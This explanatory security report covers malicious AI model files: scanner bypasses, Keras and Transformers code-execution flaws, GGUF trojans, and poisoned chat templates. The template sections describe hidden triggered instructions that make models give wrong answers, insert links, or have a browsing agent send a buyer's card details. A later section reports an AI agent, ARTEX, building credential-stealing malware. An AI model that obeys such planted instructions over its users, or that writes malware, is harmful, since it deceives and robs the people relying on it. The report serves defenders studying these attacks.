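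JFrog then found another problem with extensions, CVE-2025-10155. PickleScan chose a scanning method from the model file's own extension, while PyTorch looked at the contents. If the extension didn't match the contents, PickleScan could fail and miss a pickle that PyTorch opened normally. JFrog reported this and two other flaws in June 2025, and the maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September.

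These fixes did not remove the underlying problem. Following an earlier study, Qin and colleagues packed seven malicious files in unusual but valid ways. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of them, although the intended loading functions opened all seven. Each scanner has to imitate several loaders, and those loaders accept many kinds of packaging.

Trail of Bits points out that one file can be valid in two formats at once. One program might read it as a harmless model in the first format, while another reads it as a malicious model in the second. Fickling can identify some of these files and report both formats.

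A normal-looking list of imports is reliable only if the scanner reads the file correctly. Ohayon and colleagues found a joblib file on Hugging Face whose listed imports were typical of a scikit-learn model, but loading the file ran a system command.

### When an error ends the scan

The pickle machine executes each opcode as it reads it, so the opcodes near the beginning of a file still run even if the file is damaged near the end. A scanner that requires a valid file before giving a verdict may never report a dangerous function near the beginning.

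In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face. Each model's pickle had a reverse shell at the start and was broken shortly after that point, a technique ReversingLabs named nullifAI. Hugging Face's scanners had not labelled either model unsafe.

The two models also used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, so `torch.load` could not open them directly. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan didn't flag them, and says the models look more like a proof of concept than an attack on real users.

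To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers made a harmless test pickle that wrote a text file to disk, and a second copy damaged just before the end. PickleScan gave a warning for the intact copy. For the damaged one, it reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the damaged copy also ended in an error, but only after Python had written the text file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles.

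ZIP archives caused similar failures. Sonatype found that when an archive gave inconsistent names for the same file, PickleScan stopped with an error but PyTorch still loaded the model (CVE-2025-1944). JFrog found a problem with the checksums that a ZIP archive keeps for its contents (CVE-2025-10156). Python's standard ZIP code, which PickleScan used, rejects a file with a wrong checksum, but PyTorch's standard builds skip that test. Later versions of PickleScan fixed both problems.

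In all these cases the scanner reported that something had gone wrong. But a system that reads the report may check only for the word "infected" and accept everything else, as can happen with oversized files in ClamAV. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. With ModelScan, that policy would remove many harmless files, since Qin and colleagues found that it failed on more than 200 of them.

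### When the name is on no list

A scanner can also find the right pickle, read all of it and still pass an attack because its denylist is incomplete. Sonatype's remaining finding, CVE-2025-1716, involved a function missing from PickleScan's list that could install an outside package while the model was loading. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had found more missing functions. Trail of Bits uploaded to Hugging Face a test pickle that could fetch a different model from the internet, and none of the scanners there flagged it. The denylist in Fickling's generic check also omitted several dangerous modules, according to OSV.

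A scanner can underrate a dangerous import even when the module is on its denylist. PickleScan's denylist included a standard Python module that can start other programs, but the scanner only looked for an exact match. If a pickle imported from a submodule, which has a longer name, PickleScan rated the import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". The lower rating mattered because many harmless models also receive it. JFrog reported the flaw as CVE-2025-10157, and PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed it.

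Some functions are hard to classify even when a scanner's developers know about them. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face marked as safe even though it used a function from the Transformers library to download and load a second, malicious model. The function has legitimate uses, and the first file contained no harmful code of its own. JFrog says its scanner would have caught the attack when it examined the first model, and Curation would have blocked the download of the second.

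The dangerous function's name may not appear in the usual place. Pickle has a little-used feature that lets a file refer to a function by number, using a table in Python's memory. Qin and colleagues built two test files that changed this table during loading so that a number referred to a dangerous function. ModelScan scanned both files and passed them. Fickling crashed on both because of a bug in how it reads such files.

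PickleScan flagged both because it didn't recognise the name of the module that manages the table. It did not identify which function the number stood for. The same rule of flagging any unfamiliar name probably also causes most of the "caution" labels on harmless models.

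## Which other files in a model repository can run code?

A pickle scanner can classify every pickle in a repository correctly and still miss an attack, because other kinds of file can also run code. Some are designed to do so. A Keras model can contain Python functions, a llamafile is a complete program, and Hugging Face's Transformers library can run Python files that come with a model. Other attacks exploit bugs in the loading libraries to run code even when the user has chosen settings that should block it.

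The table covers the intended features, where the main questions are what triggers the code and whether anything blocks it by default.

| Route | What triggers the code | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda layer in a Keras model | Loading the model | Safe mode blocks it in `.keras` files |
| File operation in a TensorFlow SavedModel | Running the model | TensorFlow executes it |
| Llamafile | Launching the file | Runs like any other program |
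| Python file named in `config.json` | Loading the model with Transformers | Blocked unless the user agrees |
| Helper script | A user running the script | No loading library is in a position to block it |

### Functions and file operations inside a model

Keras builds a neural network from layers, most of which do a standard calculation. A Lambda layer instead holds a function that the model's developer wrote, and Keras can save that function's code in the model file. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that an attacker can put a payload there, which runs when somebody loads the model. A scanner can easily detect a Lambda layer, but it has to work out what the saved function does to judge whether the layer is harmful.

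Keras has restricted this feature over time. According to Casey and colleagues, versions after 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define the function, so the model file alone is no longer enough to run it. Keras 3 also has a safe mode, on by default, that rejects Python code embedded in a model. A developer can switch it off with one argument, as with PyTorch's weights-only restriction.

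TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations. Most of these do arithmetic, but some TensorFlow operations read and write files, and an attacker could add one that overwrites a file. The SavedModel needs to contain only the operation's name and inputs, because the code is already in TensorFlow. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) introduces a scanner from the security company Socket. Jiang classes unsafe operations as runtime attacks, separate from attacks during loading. A test that loads the model in isolation but never gives it any input could therefore miss them. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks using SavedModel, so it is a less urgent threat than pickle.

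### Models that are also programs

A llamafile combines a model's weights and the software that runs them in one file, which the user launches like any other application. On Linux and macOS, the user first has to mark the file as executable, but this is normal for a llamafile and no reason for suspicion. There is no separate loader whose settings could restrict what the file does.

Jiang gives an example of a llamafile in which somebody had added a command to the start-up script, the short piece of code that unpacks and starts the main program. The command created an empty file called `/tmp/r`, which is harmless, and the repository's name suggests a demonstration. But an attacker could have put any other command there without changing the weights. The repository is about 700 MB, and this file is presumably almost all of it. That is over VirusTotal's upload limit and far over ClamAV's default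 limit, even though a scanner would need to read only the start-up script to find the added command.

A file with a clean start-up script can still be malicious, because an attacker could replace the main program instead. Antivirus software should be more useful here than it is for pickles, because it was built to examine unfamiliar executables.

### Python files named in the configuration

Researchers can publish a new kind of model before Transformers supports it by including the model's code as Python files in the repository. The `auto_map` field in `config.json` specifies which class to use and which file contains it. When somebody loads the model and allows custom code, Transformers downloads and imports the files, so a payload in their top-level code can finish running before Transformers reads any weights.

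The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether Python code from a model repository can run, and it is false by default. Changing it to true lets that code do anything the user can do on that computer. The setting applies equally to code that defines a new layer and code that opens a reverse shell. Someone who needs a model with custom code therefore has to read the Python files, trust the publisher or do without the model.

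### Scripts for the user to run

The simplest method is to ask the user to run a script, as the fake OpenAI repository did. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* argues that any reasonably cautious engineer would hesitate to do this. But model descriptions often include legitimate code for loading the model, so an instruction to run code is not unusual in itself.

A script can also activate a payload that would otherwise do nothing. ONNX and TorchScript files can carry metadata, such as notes on how the model was produced. Casey and colleagues put a command in this metadata and describe how an attacker could supply a script that loads the model, extracts the command and executes it. A scanner that examines only the model would find text that the loader does not execute, while one that examines only the script might miss the command. The same method works for Lambda layers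 in newer versions of Keras, because the attacker's script can define the missing function.

### Keras flaws that bypassed safe mode

Users have a chance to refuse each of the features above, but a vulnerability in the loading library can take that choice away, as two of the flaws found in Keras in 2025 show.

A `.keras` file is an archive that contains a `config.json` file describing the model's layers. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-122* (2025) explains that an attacker could edit this file to name any Python module and function, and the arguments to pass it. Keras would then call the function while loading the model, even in safe mode. This flaw, CVE-2025-1550, let a JSON file do roughly what pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes can do. The OSV record gives 3.8.0 as the first fixed version, but Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-1550 keras* gives 3.9, so it is safer to treat 3.8 as vulnerable.

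In August 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) described an attack that bypassed that fix, CVE-2025-8747, by using Keras's built-in modules with malicious arguments. The attack worked with the default settings and could overwrite files on the user's computer, which in many cases could lead to code execution. It affected versions 3.0.0 through 3.10.0, and Keras fixed it in 3.11.0. As with `getattr` in pickles, a function from a trusted library can be dangerous if an attacker chooses its arguments.

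### The Transformers flaw reported in June 2026

On June 4, 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model run an attacker's code even when `trust_remote_code` was false. Pluto Security had found it and told Hugging Face in February.

The flaw involved attention, the part of a language model that works out how the words in a text relate to each other. Transformers can speed this up with specialised code called a kernel, which it can download from Hugging Face as a Python package. Pluto Security traces the attack through four steps:

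1. The attacker adds a field called `_attn_implementation_internal` to the model's `config.json` and sets it to the name of another Hugging Face repository.
2. Transformers copies the field into its own settings without checking whether a downloaded file should be able to change it.
3. The value has the form `owner/repository`, so Transformers treats it as the address of a kernel and downloads the package.
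4. Transformers imports the package, and Python runs the attacker's code.

The user sees no warning, and the model can load normally afterwards. The model's own repository doesn't need to contain any Python, because the malicious code is in the kernel repository. A search of the company's programs for `trust_remote_code=True` would find nothing.

Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the problem. When Transformers read a configuration, it overrode the public version of the attention setting, but not the internal one. It also removed the internal field whenever it saved a model, so a configuration saved in the usual way shouldn't contain that field. If a scanner finds it in a downloaded model, somebody has probably edited the file by hand.

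Pluto Security says the vulnerability affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only on computers with the optional `kernels` package. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably right, since it identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code. Both accounts give version 5.3.0 as the fix. That version, released on March 4, 2026, stops a downloaded configuration from triggering the kernel loader and asks for consent before loading an untrusted kernel. The MITRE record includes a late-May assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation.

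Developers downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times in the 27 weeks before the fix. However, the flaw affected only machines that also had the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, since servers with expensive graphics processors are more likely to have the package. It may well be right about which machines were vulnerable, but there must have been far fewer of them than the 232 million downloads suggest. The slow uptake of the fix is a more serious concern, as affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads nearly three months after its release.

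### Checks in the wrong place

Hugging Face's diffusers library, which loads image-generation models, had similar problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three vulnerabilities that the security company Zafran found. All three arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another.

Because of a trivial programming mistake, diffusers turned a missing value into the filename `None.py` when the user did not name a custom Python file. The trust check ignored this file, but the loader ran it if the repository contained one. Another flaw arose because diffusers made two requests to the hub, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the configuration from the first. An attacker who changed the configuration between them could get custom code past the check. Timing the change to catch a particular user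 would be difficult, but Zafran pointed out that someone who controlled a popular repository could switch the file back and forth until it worked on somebody.

Version 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code, so the library can no longer check one file and run another. PyTorch's weights-only loader has the same advantage.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder problem in Transformers versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1, which save `custom_generate/generate.py` before asking whether the user trusts it. If the user says no, the file does not run, but it stays in the local cache, where a later load that the user trusts might use it. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the warning on September 1, and advised users to inspect or clear the cache.

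### The AI agent that stole its own passwords

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. It looked like a version of Meta's Llama, but its files contained a program that steals credentials. JFrog published its findings the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup summarises in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

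The attacker prepared several ways to run the code. The `auto_map` field pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same payload, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code. Users with current versions of PyTorch and Transformers and default settings would have been safe from all of these, but those who set `trust_remote_code` to true would not.

Once running, the program collected environment variables and looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token stored in the payload. Sending the data to Hugging Face made the theft harder to notice, because a server that loads models has good reason to contact the site, though much less reason to upload anything there.

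The program first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it. This run was evidently a test, and it published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password. From the leaked data, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the creator was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Criminals were already using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates, according to *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026). JFrog has not identified the person directing this agent.

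The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the fake Llama appeared, the same account, now under another name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its code searched for model folders and database settings, which suggests the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform.

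Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim. ThreatRoundup warns that the method would be easy to repeat under a new name. The missing weights could have been a clue, since the supposed seven-billion-parameter model couldn't work without them. A scanner could quickly check for missing weights, although some legitimate repositories contain only code.

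### What ordinary source-code scanning can add

A scanner that reads only weight files would have found nothing wrong with `mistral-7b-utterance`. It would also miss a Python file named in `auto_map`, a modified Keras configuration or a reference to a malicious kernel. In all of these attacks, the weights can be genuine or absent. A scanner that checks only the weights should therefore state in its report that it did not check the rest of the repository.

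Much of what remains is ordinary source code, which package scanners can already analyse. Among other behaviours, they check for code that reads credentials, which the ARTEX payload did quite openly. False alarms may be easier to manage than they are for packages, because the code that defines a model mostly describes calculations and rarely needs to read a Kubernetes token. Code scanning also helps protect against bugs that nobody has discovered yet. A scanner that examined every Python file would have checked `None.py` even if its developers didn't know that diffusers might run it.

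Socket scans both kinds of file, and the results should be read together because an attack can be split between them, as in one of Jiang's examples. A repository called `tensorflow-injection` contained a file, `layer.py`, that defined a Keras layer able to run any Python text it received. The text was in the model's `config.json`, and it ran a shell command to read `/etc/passwd`, a Linux file that lists a computer's user accounts. Socket flagged both files as malware. It also reported a call to `eval` in `layer.py` as a separate, less serious alert, which the example policy ignored. The announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the scanner would flag an honest research group's code.

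Source-code scanning is weaker when the malicious code is outside the repository being scanned. To catch the Transformers attack, a scanner would have to recognise the field in `config.json`, follow it to the kernel repository and scan the package there. The attacker could still change the package after the scan. The same is true of the malware that the fake OpenAI repository fetched from other sites.

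Whether a file is dangerous also depends on the user's software. A `.keras` file that exploits CVE-2025-8747 is dangerous with Keras 3.10, but the exploit should fail with 3.11. A company can deal with this part of the problem by using its usual package checks to block the vulnerable versions of Keras, Transformers and diffusers.

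## Can a model file that runs no code still carry malware?

A malicious program on a disk does nothing until Windows starts it, an interpreter such as Python executes it, or a bug makes another program run it by mistake. Data formats such as GGUF and safetensors prevent the most direct way of running it, because their loaders copy numbers and text out of a file without executing them. But this also means there is little reason for the loaders to check what the contents are. An attacker can therefore store a whole program in a GGUF file, where it stays inactive until somebody extracts and runs it.

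In November 2026, an attacker put malware in a GGUF model file on Hugging Face and used the model's replies to get users to start it. The attack relied on two features of the GGUF format. Files can contain bytes that no loader reads, and most include a short program that formats each conversation.

### Space after the last tensor

A GGUF file begins with its header and metadata, then a table with one entry per tensor. In ggml's specification, each entry gives the tensor's name, dimensions, number type and offset (its distance from the start of the weights). The weights come last, after a few zero bytes of padding that make them begin at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, 32 by default.

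The header has no field for the total length of the weights. A loader uses the table to find each tensor and reads only those bytes. Suppose the weights start at byte 4,096, and the last tensor begins 1,000,000 bytes after that and is 200,000 bytes long. The model then ends at byte 1,204,096. If the file is 1,704,096 bytes long, no table entry refers to the last 500,000 bytes. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the model works normally and no runtime warns about the extra data.

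Reading only the listed bytes helps large models load quickly. But a loader could compare the end of the last tensor with the length of the file in almost no time, so speed doesn't explain why this check is missing.

### Why safetensors rejects extra bytes

Safetensors used to have the same weakness, which Trail of Bits found during an outside audit of the format in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, explain that the loader checked that each tensor immediately followed the previous one, but not that the last one reached the end of the file, so anyone could append data, including a complete file in another format.

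The auditors were mainly worried about polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, such as a clean safetensors model that is also a backdoored Keras model. To demonstrate the problem, they published their report as a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive containing four sample polyglots.

Hugging Face fixed this before the final report came out in May 2023. The loader's source code on docs.rs, a site for Rust software documentation, shows that the check is a single sum:

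8 bytes + length of the header + length of the tensors = length of the file

If the two sides differ by even one byte, the loader refuses the file. It also rejects gaps between tensors, so every byte after the header must belong to a tensor.

This prevents an attacker from adding a program after the last tensor, but not from putting one inside a tensor. According to the format's rules on docs.rs, the loader doesn't check tensor values. A publisher could declare an extra tensor and fill it with a program, although the software that uses the model might report an unexpected tensor.

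### The program that formats a conversation

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show who wrote each part. A chat template builds that text from the separate messages. The template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions, loops and string operations. The inference engine (the software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama) executes the template before every reply.

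GGUF stores the template in its metadata as ordinary text. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format usually have the same kind of template in a separate file, such as `tokenizer_config.json`, so choosing another format doesn't avoid the problem.

The loader reads the template as text, but another part of the same software executes it, normally with restrictions that stop it from opening files or starting programs. The template still determines the model's input, so an attacker can use it to add instructions.

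Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the change as a rule with two cases. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, and let p be the attacker's instruction. The altered template, T′, works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, T′(m) = p + T(m).
- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

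The template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the text the model receives, ahead of any instructions from the company running the model. Models learn in training to give text in that position high priority. The user doesn't see the instruction, because the chat window shows the messages, not the text the template makes from them. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the change either, because without the trigger phrase the model receives the same text as before. The attacker adds fewer than ten lines to a template that can run to hundreds.

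Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* first described this attack on GGUF files in July 2025. It also warned that an attacker could make the repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one.

### How well poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights. In the first test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger.

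The models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average with the clean template and no trigger. This fell to 15% with both the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone made little difference. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, one model said the capital of Australia was Sydney.

Some models were more resistant than others. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, but was still 67.6% for Qwen3 with four billion weights. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be more vulnerable, but they did not establish that one causes the other.

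A second test instructed the models to include the attacker's web link in their answers. They did so in 90% of cases when the link was visible, 81% when it was inside an HTML comment, and 67% when it was encoded in base64. Without the trigger, they never included it.

The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, because each engine gives the model essentially the same text.

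The attack is more dangerous when the model controls an agent, which can act on a hidden instruction instead of only writing about it. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent was buying two items from a mock shop. When the checkout form appeared, the words "Card Number" and "CVV" triggered the template, and the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase. The agent leaked the details in all four trials that reached the checkout and in none of the three that didn't.

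Two larger agent benchmarks also support the result of the four demonstrations. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Most existing defences had almost no effect, because they deal with instructions hidden in web pages, emails or tool descriptions. On the other benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every normal task.

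Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and a screenshot of one shows a completed security scan with no warning. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they downloaded.

### Three searches for malicious GGUF files

Splunk, a data-analysis software company, looked for poisoned templates in early 2026. Its scanner, described in Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, enough to read the metadata. Hodgkinson narrowed the results to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, found nothing malicious and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

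That review may not have been very thorough. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct chat templates on Hugging Face in April 2026, far more than Hodgkinson examined closely. *Canary*, another 2026 audit, found 24 dangerous templates. Four only steered the model, and one of these added a link to the conversation and told the model not to mention "these hidden instructions". The other 20 tried to run code on the computer, which works only if the inference engine has a particular kind of flaw.

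The security project Malspark ran a broader scan on November 26, 2026. It covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The scan checked templates and also looked for bytes after the last tensor.

| Scan | Coverage | What it examined | What it found |
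|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, early 2026 | About 156,000 GGUF models | Templates | Nothing malicious |
| *Canary*, 2026 | About 185,000 GGUF models | Templates and file structure | 24 dangerous templates |
| Düzgün for Malspark, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories, among 3.27 million of all kinds | Templates and extra bytes | 5 malicious models |

It is unclear why Malspark counted so few models after *Canary* had found 24 templates. Some of the 24 may have been experiments (the model with the hidden link had "test" in its name), and others may have gone offline. *Canary* reports zero false positives but describes its findings as prompts for review, not verdicts.

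Five malicious models among 226,310 repositories is about one in 45,000. The five had been downloaded 2,428 times by November 27. The title of Düzgün's article calls these downloads "2400+ Victims", although the article explains that a count of downloads is not a count of people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

### The trojan that needed a user

Most of the downloads (1,946) were of two models from an account named Mir2k. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reconstructs the campaign. On November 22, the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests.

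Both GGUF files had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. In the first file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus signatures usually match.

The chat templates were clean at first, so the models gave normal answers and nothing started the trojan. On November 26, the attacker replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates added a message in French instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user ran that line, it found the largest GGUF file in the user's profile folder, copied the trojan from the end of that file and started it. The command would presumably have failed if the folder held a larger GGUF file from another source.

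The attack therefore required someone to copy a command from the model's answer and run it, not just load the model or chat with it. This makes the attack less reliable than a malicious pickle, but people who use models for technical help are used to getting commands in the answers.

The trojan, which its author named ollie, was 11.47 MB, mostly because it included the anonymity software Tor. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it could steal browser passwords, target two cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes, and ending its process would crash Windows.

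Anyone who downloaded the models before November 26 has the trojan but not the template that activates it. A reviewer who read the templates on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, but a check for extra bytes would have caught both files from the day they were uploaded.

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. The more popular model also exceeded the 2 GB limit of Hugging Face's virus scan, since its nine billion weights take up more than that even at two bits each.

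### The instruction for an agent

The other three models, with 482 downloads between them, came from an account named timdedid. They were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, which the account advertised to people interested in cybersecurity. These files contained no trojan, but when the user's latest message included "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window.

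This attack relied on an agent, rather than a person, to run the command. It could work only if the model was controlling an agent with a PowerShell tool, the agent was allowed to run the command, and the model obeyed. It is hard to judge whether such a small model would obey. The Qwen3 models that Fogel and colleagues tested were among the more resistant, but the smallest had four billion weights. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

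By November 28, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, and Faisal reports that the download count had reached 2,807. A copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library the next day, with 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed from its SHA-256 checksum that it was the same file.

### Malware inside the weights

Researchers had hidden malware in models years before these attacks. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier. About a fifth of the file was then malware, but the model's accuracy fell by no more than 1%. None of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the file.

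The method worked because a neural network can tolerate a lot of damage to its weights. Wang and colleagues chose weights that had little effect on the results and overwrote them completely, according to a later paper, *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023). That paper tested a simpler method, which changes only the last few bits of every weight and doesn't require identifying which weights matter.

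This does so little harm because a standard 32-bit weight has 23 bits for its digits, and altering the last eight changes the value by at most about 0.003%. Using those eight bits in every weight would free a quarter of the file for storage, or more than 44 MB in a model the size of AlexNet. Quantised models should have much less spare room, since a four-bit weight has few bits the model can do without.

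A model altered in either way would pass the safetensors length check, because all the hidden data is inside genuine tensors. Malspark's search for extra bytes would also have missed it. Malspark's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra bytes, but it leaves the weights unchanged, along with anything hidden in them.

Malware hidden in a model's weights can't start itself. Another program has to collect the hidden bits, put them back in order and run the result. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes triggers that start the malware only when the model produces a certain output, but *MalModel* (2024) argues that such triggers are hard to make reliable. The attacker also has to get the extraction program onto the victim's computer some other way, so hiding malware in weights is mostly useful for getting a large payload past a scanner.

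Less research has gone into finding this malware than into hiding it. Gilkarov and Dubin published a study in 2024 on detecting data hidden in the last bits of a model's weights. Removal may be easier than detection. If an attacker can change the last eight bits of every weight without harming the model, a defender can set them all to zero with about as little harm. That would destroy a payload stored in those bits and corrupt one that filled whole weights. Quantising the model would have a similar effect.

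### Bugs that turn data into running code

A flaw in the software that reads a GGUF file can let an attacker run code without help from a user or an agent. Some of these flaws are in the part that executes chat templates. llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models, originally executed templates without effective restrictions, so a malicious one could run any code on the computer. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in May 2024.

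SGLang, one of the four engines in the tests by Fogel and colleagues, had a similar problem in 2026. infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* gives this flaw, CVE-2026-5760, a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected people who had chosen GGUF partly to avoid pickle. Malicious pickles had already been running code for years, so this was not the first practical attack of its kind, despite the title. The 20 templates that *Canary* found were meant for flaws like these, and some contained reverse shells. They should fail on an engine that restricts templates properly, but fixing the engine does not stop templates that only add instructions for the model.

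Memory-safety bugs are a separate problem in the parser, the code that reads the header and the tensor table. *Security Research*, an undated repository on Hugging Face, demonstrates one in llama.cpp with a 128-byte file. The file gives a tensor such a large dimension that its calculated size is close to the highest number the program can store. When the parser rounds this size up for padding, it exceeds that limit and starts again from zero. The size then passes later checks, and llama.cpp writes past the end of the memory it reserved.

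Such errors sometimes let an attacker run code, although the demonstration file is designed only to cause a crash. A file like this doesn't need a suspicious template or extra bytes, so a scanner would have to detect that the tensor's dimensions make no sense.

The 2023 audit of safetensors found a similar mistake, in which multiplying a tensor's dimensions could produce a number too large to store. The consequences were milder because safetensors is written in Rust, a language that normally stops a program before it can read or write outside its reserved memory. A malicious file could have crashed the program that loaded it, but Dahlgren and colleagues found no way to use the bug to run code. Hugging Face had fixed it by late April 2023.

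## How can a scanner tell malicious code from ordinary model code?

A function's name often doesn't show whether a pickle is rebuilding a model or attacking the computer, as with the `getattr` calls in YOLO models. Qin and colleagues describe two harmless models that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged. One uses `getattr` to look up fixed training options. The other, a weather-forecasting model, builds its layers with `functools.partial`, which prepares a function call with some of the arguments already filled in.

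An unfamiliar function name can also hide an attack. In *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed*, Ravia (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Cato Networks had an AI agent search popular Python libraries for functions that pass their arguments to dangerous ones. The agent quickly found dozens that were missing from scanners' denylists. One of them, in the MLflow library, runs any command it receives.

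A scanner therefore needs more than a function's name. Researchers have tried using the source code of the library that made the model, the mix of opcodes in the pickle, how the pickle uses each function, and how the model behaves when it loads.

### PickleBall: what does the library need?

PickleBall, the restricted loader that Kellas and colleagues built, starts from the library and not from the model file. A library such as flair, which processes text, defines the classes that make up its models. Its source code therefore shows most of what a genuine flair pickle might import, and PickleBall uses it to build an allowlist for that library:

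1. Put the model's main class in a queue.
2. Take a class from the queue. If it has a `__reduce__` method, find the function that this method returns. Add the function to a list of permitted imports and to a separate list of permitted calls, and add the types of its arguments to the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, add the class to the list of imports only. Add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
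4. Continue until the queue is empty. No class enters twice, so the process always ends.

Across 16 libraries, PickleBall permitted between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. A malicious pickle can therefore import many names but run few functions. PickleBall also stops a pickle from renaming an imported function to look like a permitted one.

Python lets programs change objects while they run, so an analysis of the source code misses some names. When a pickle imports an unlisted name, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way, because the missing names belonged to leftover training information that nothing used.

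Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones, which gave the same results as when Python loaded them normally. It failed on the other 51 (20.2%). PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked every malicious model, but refused 95 harmless ones. PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and adds less than a millisecond to a typical load.

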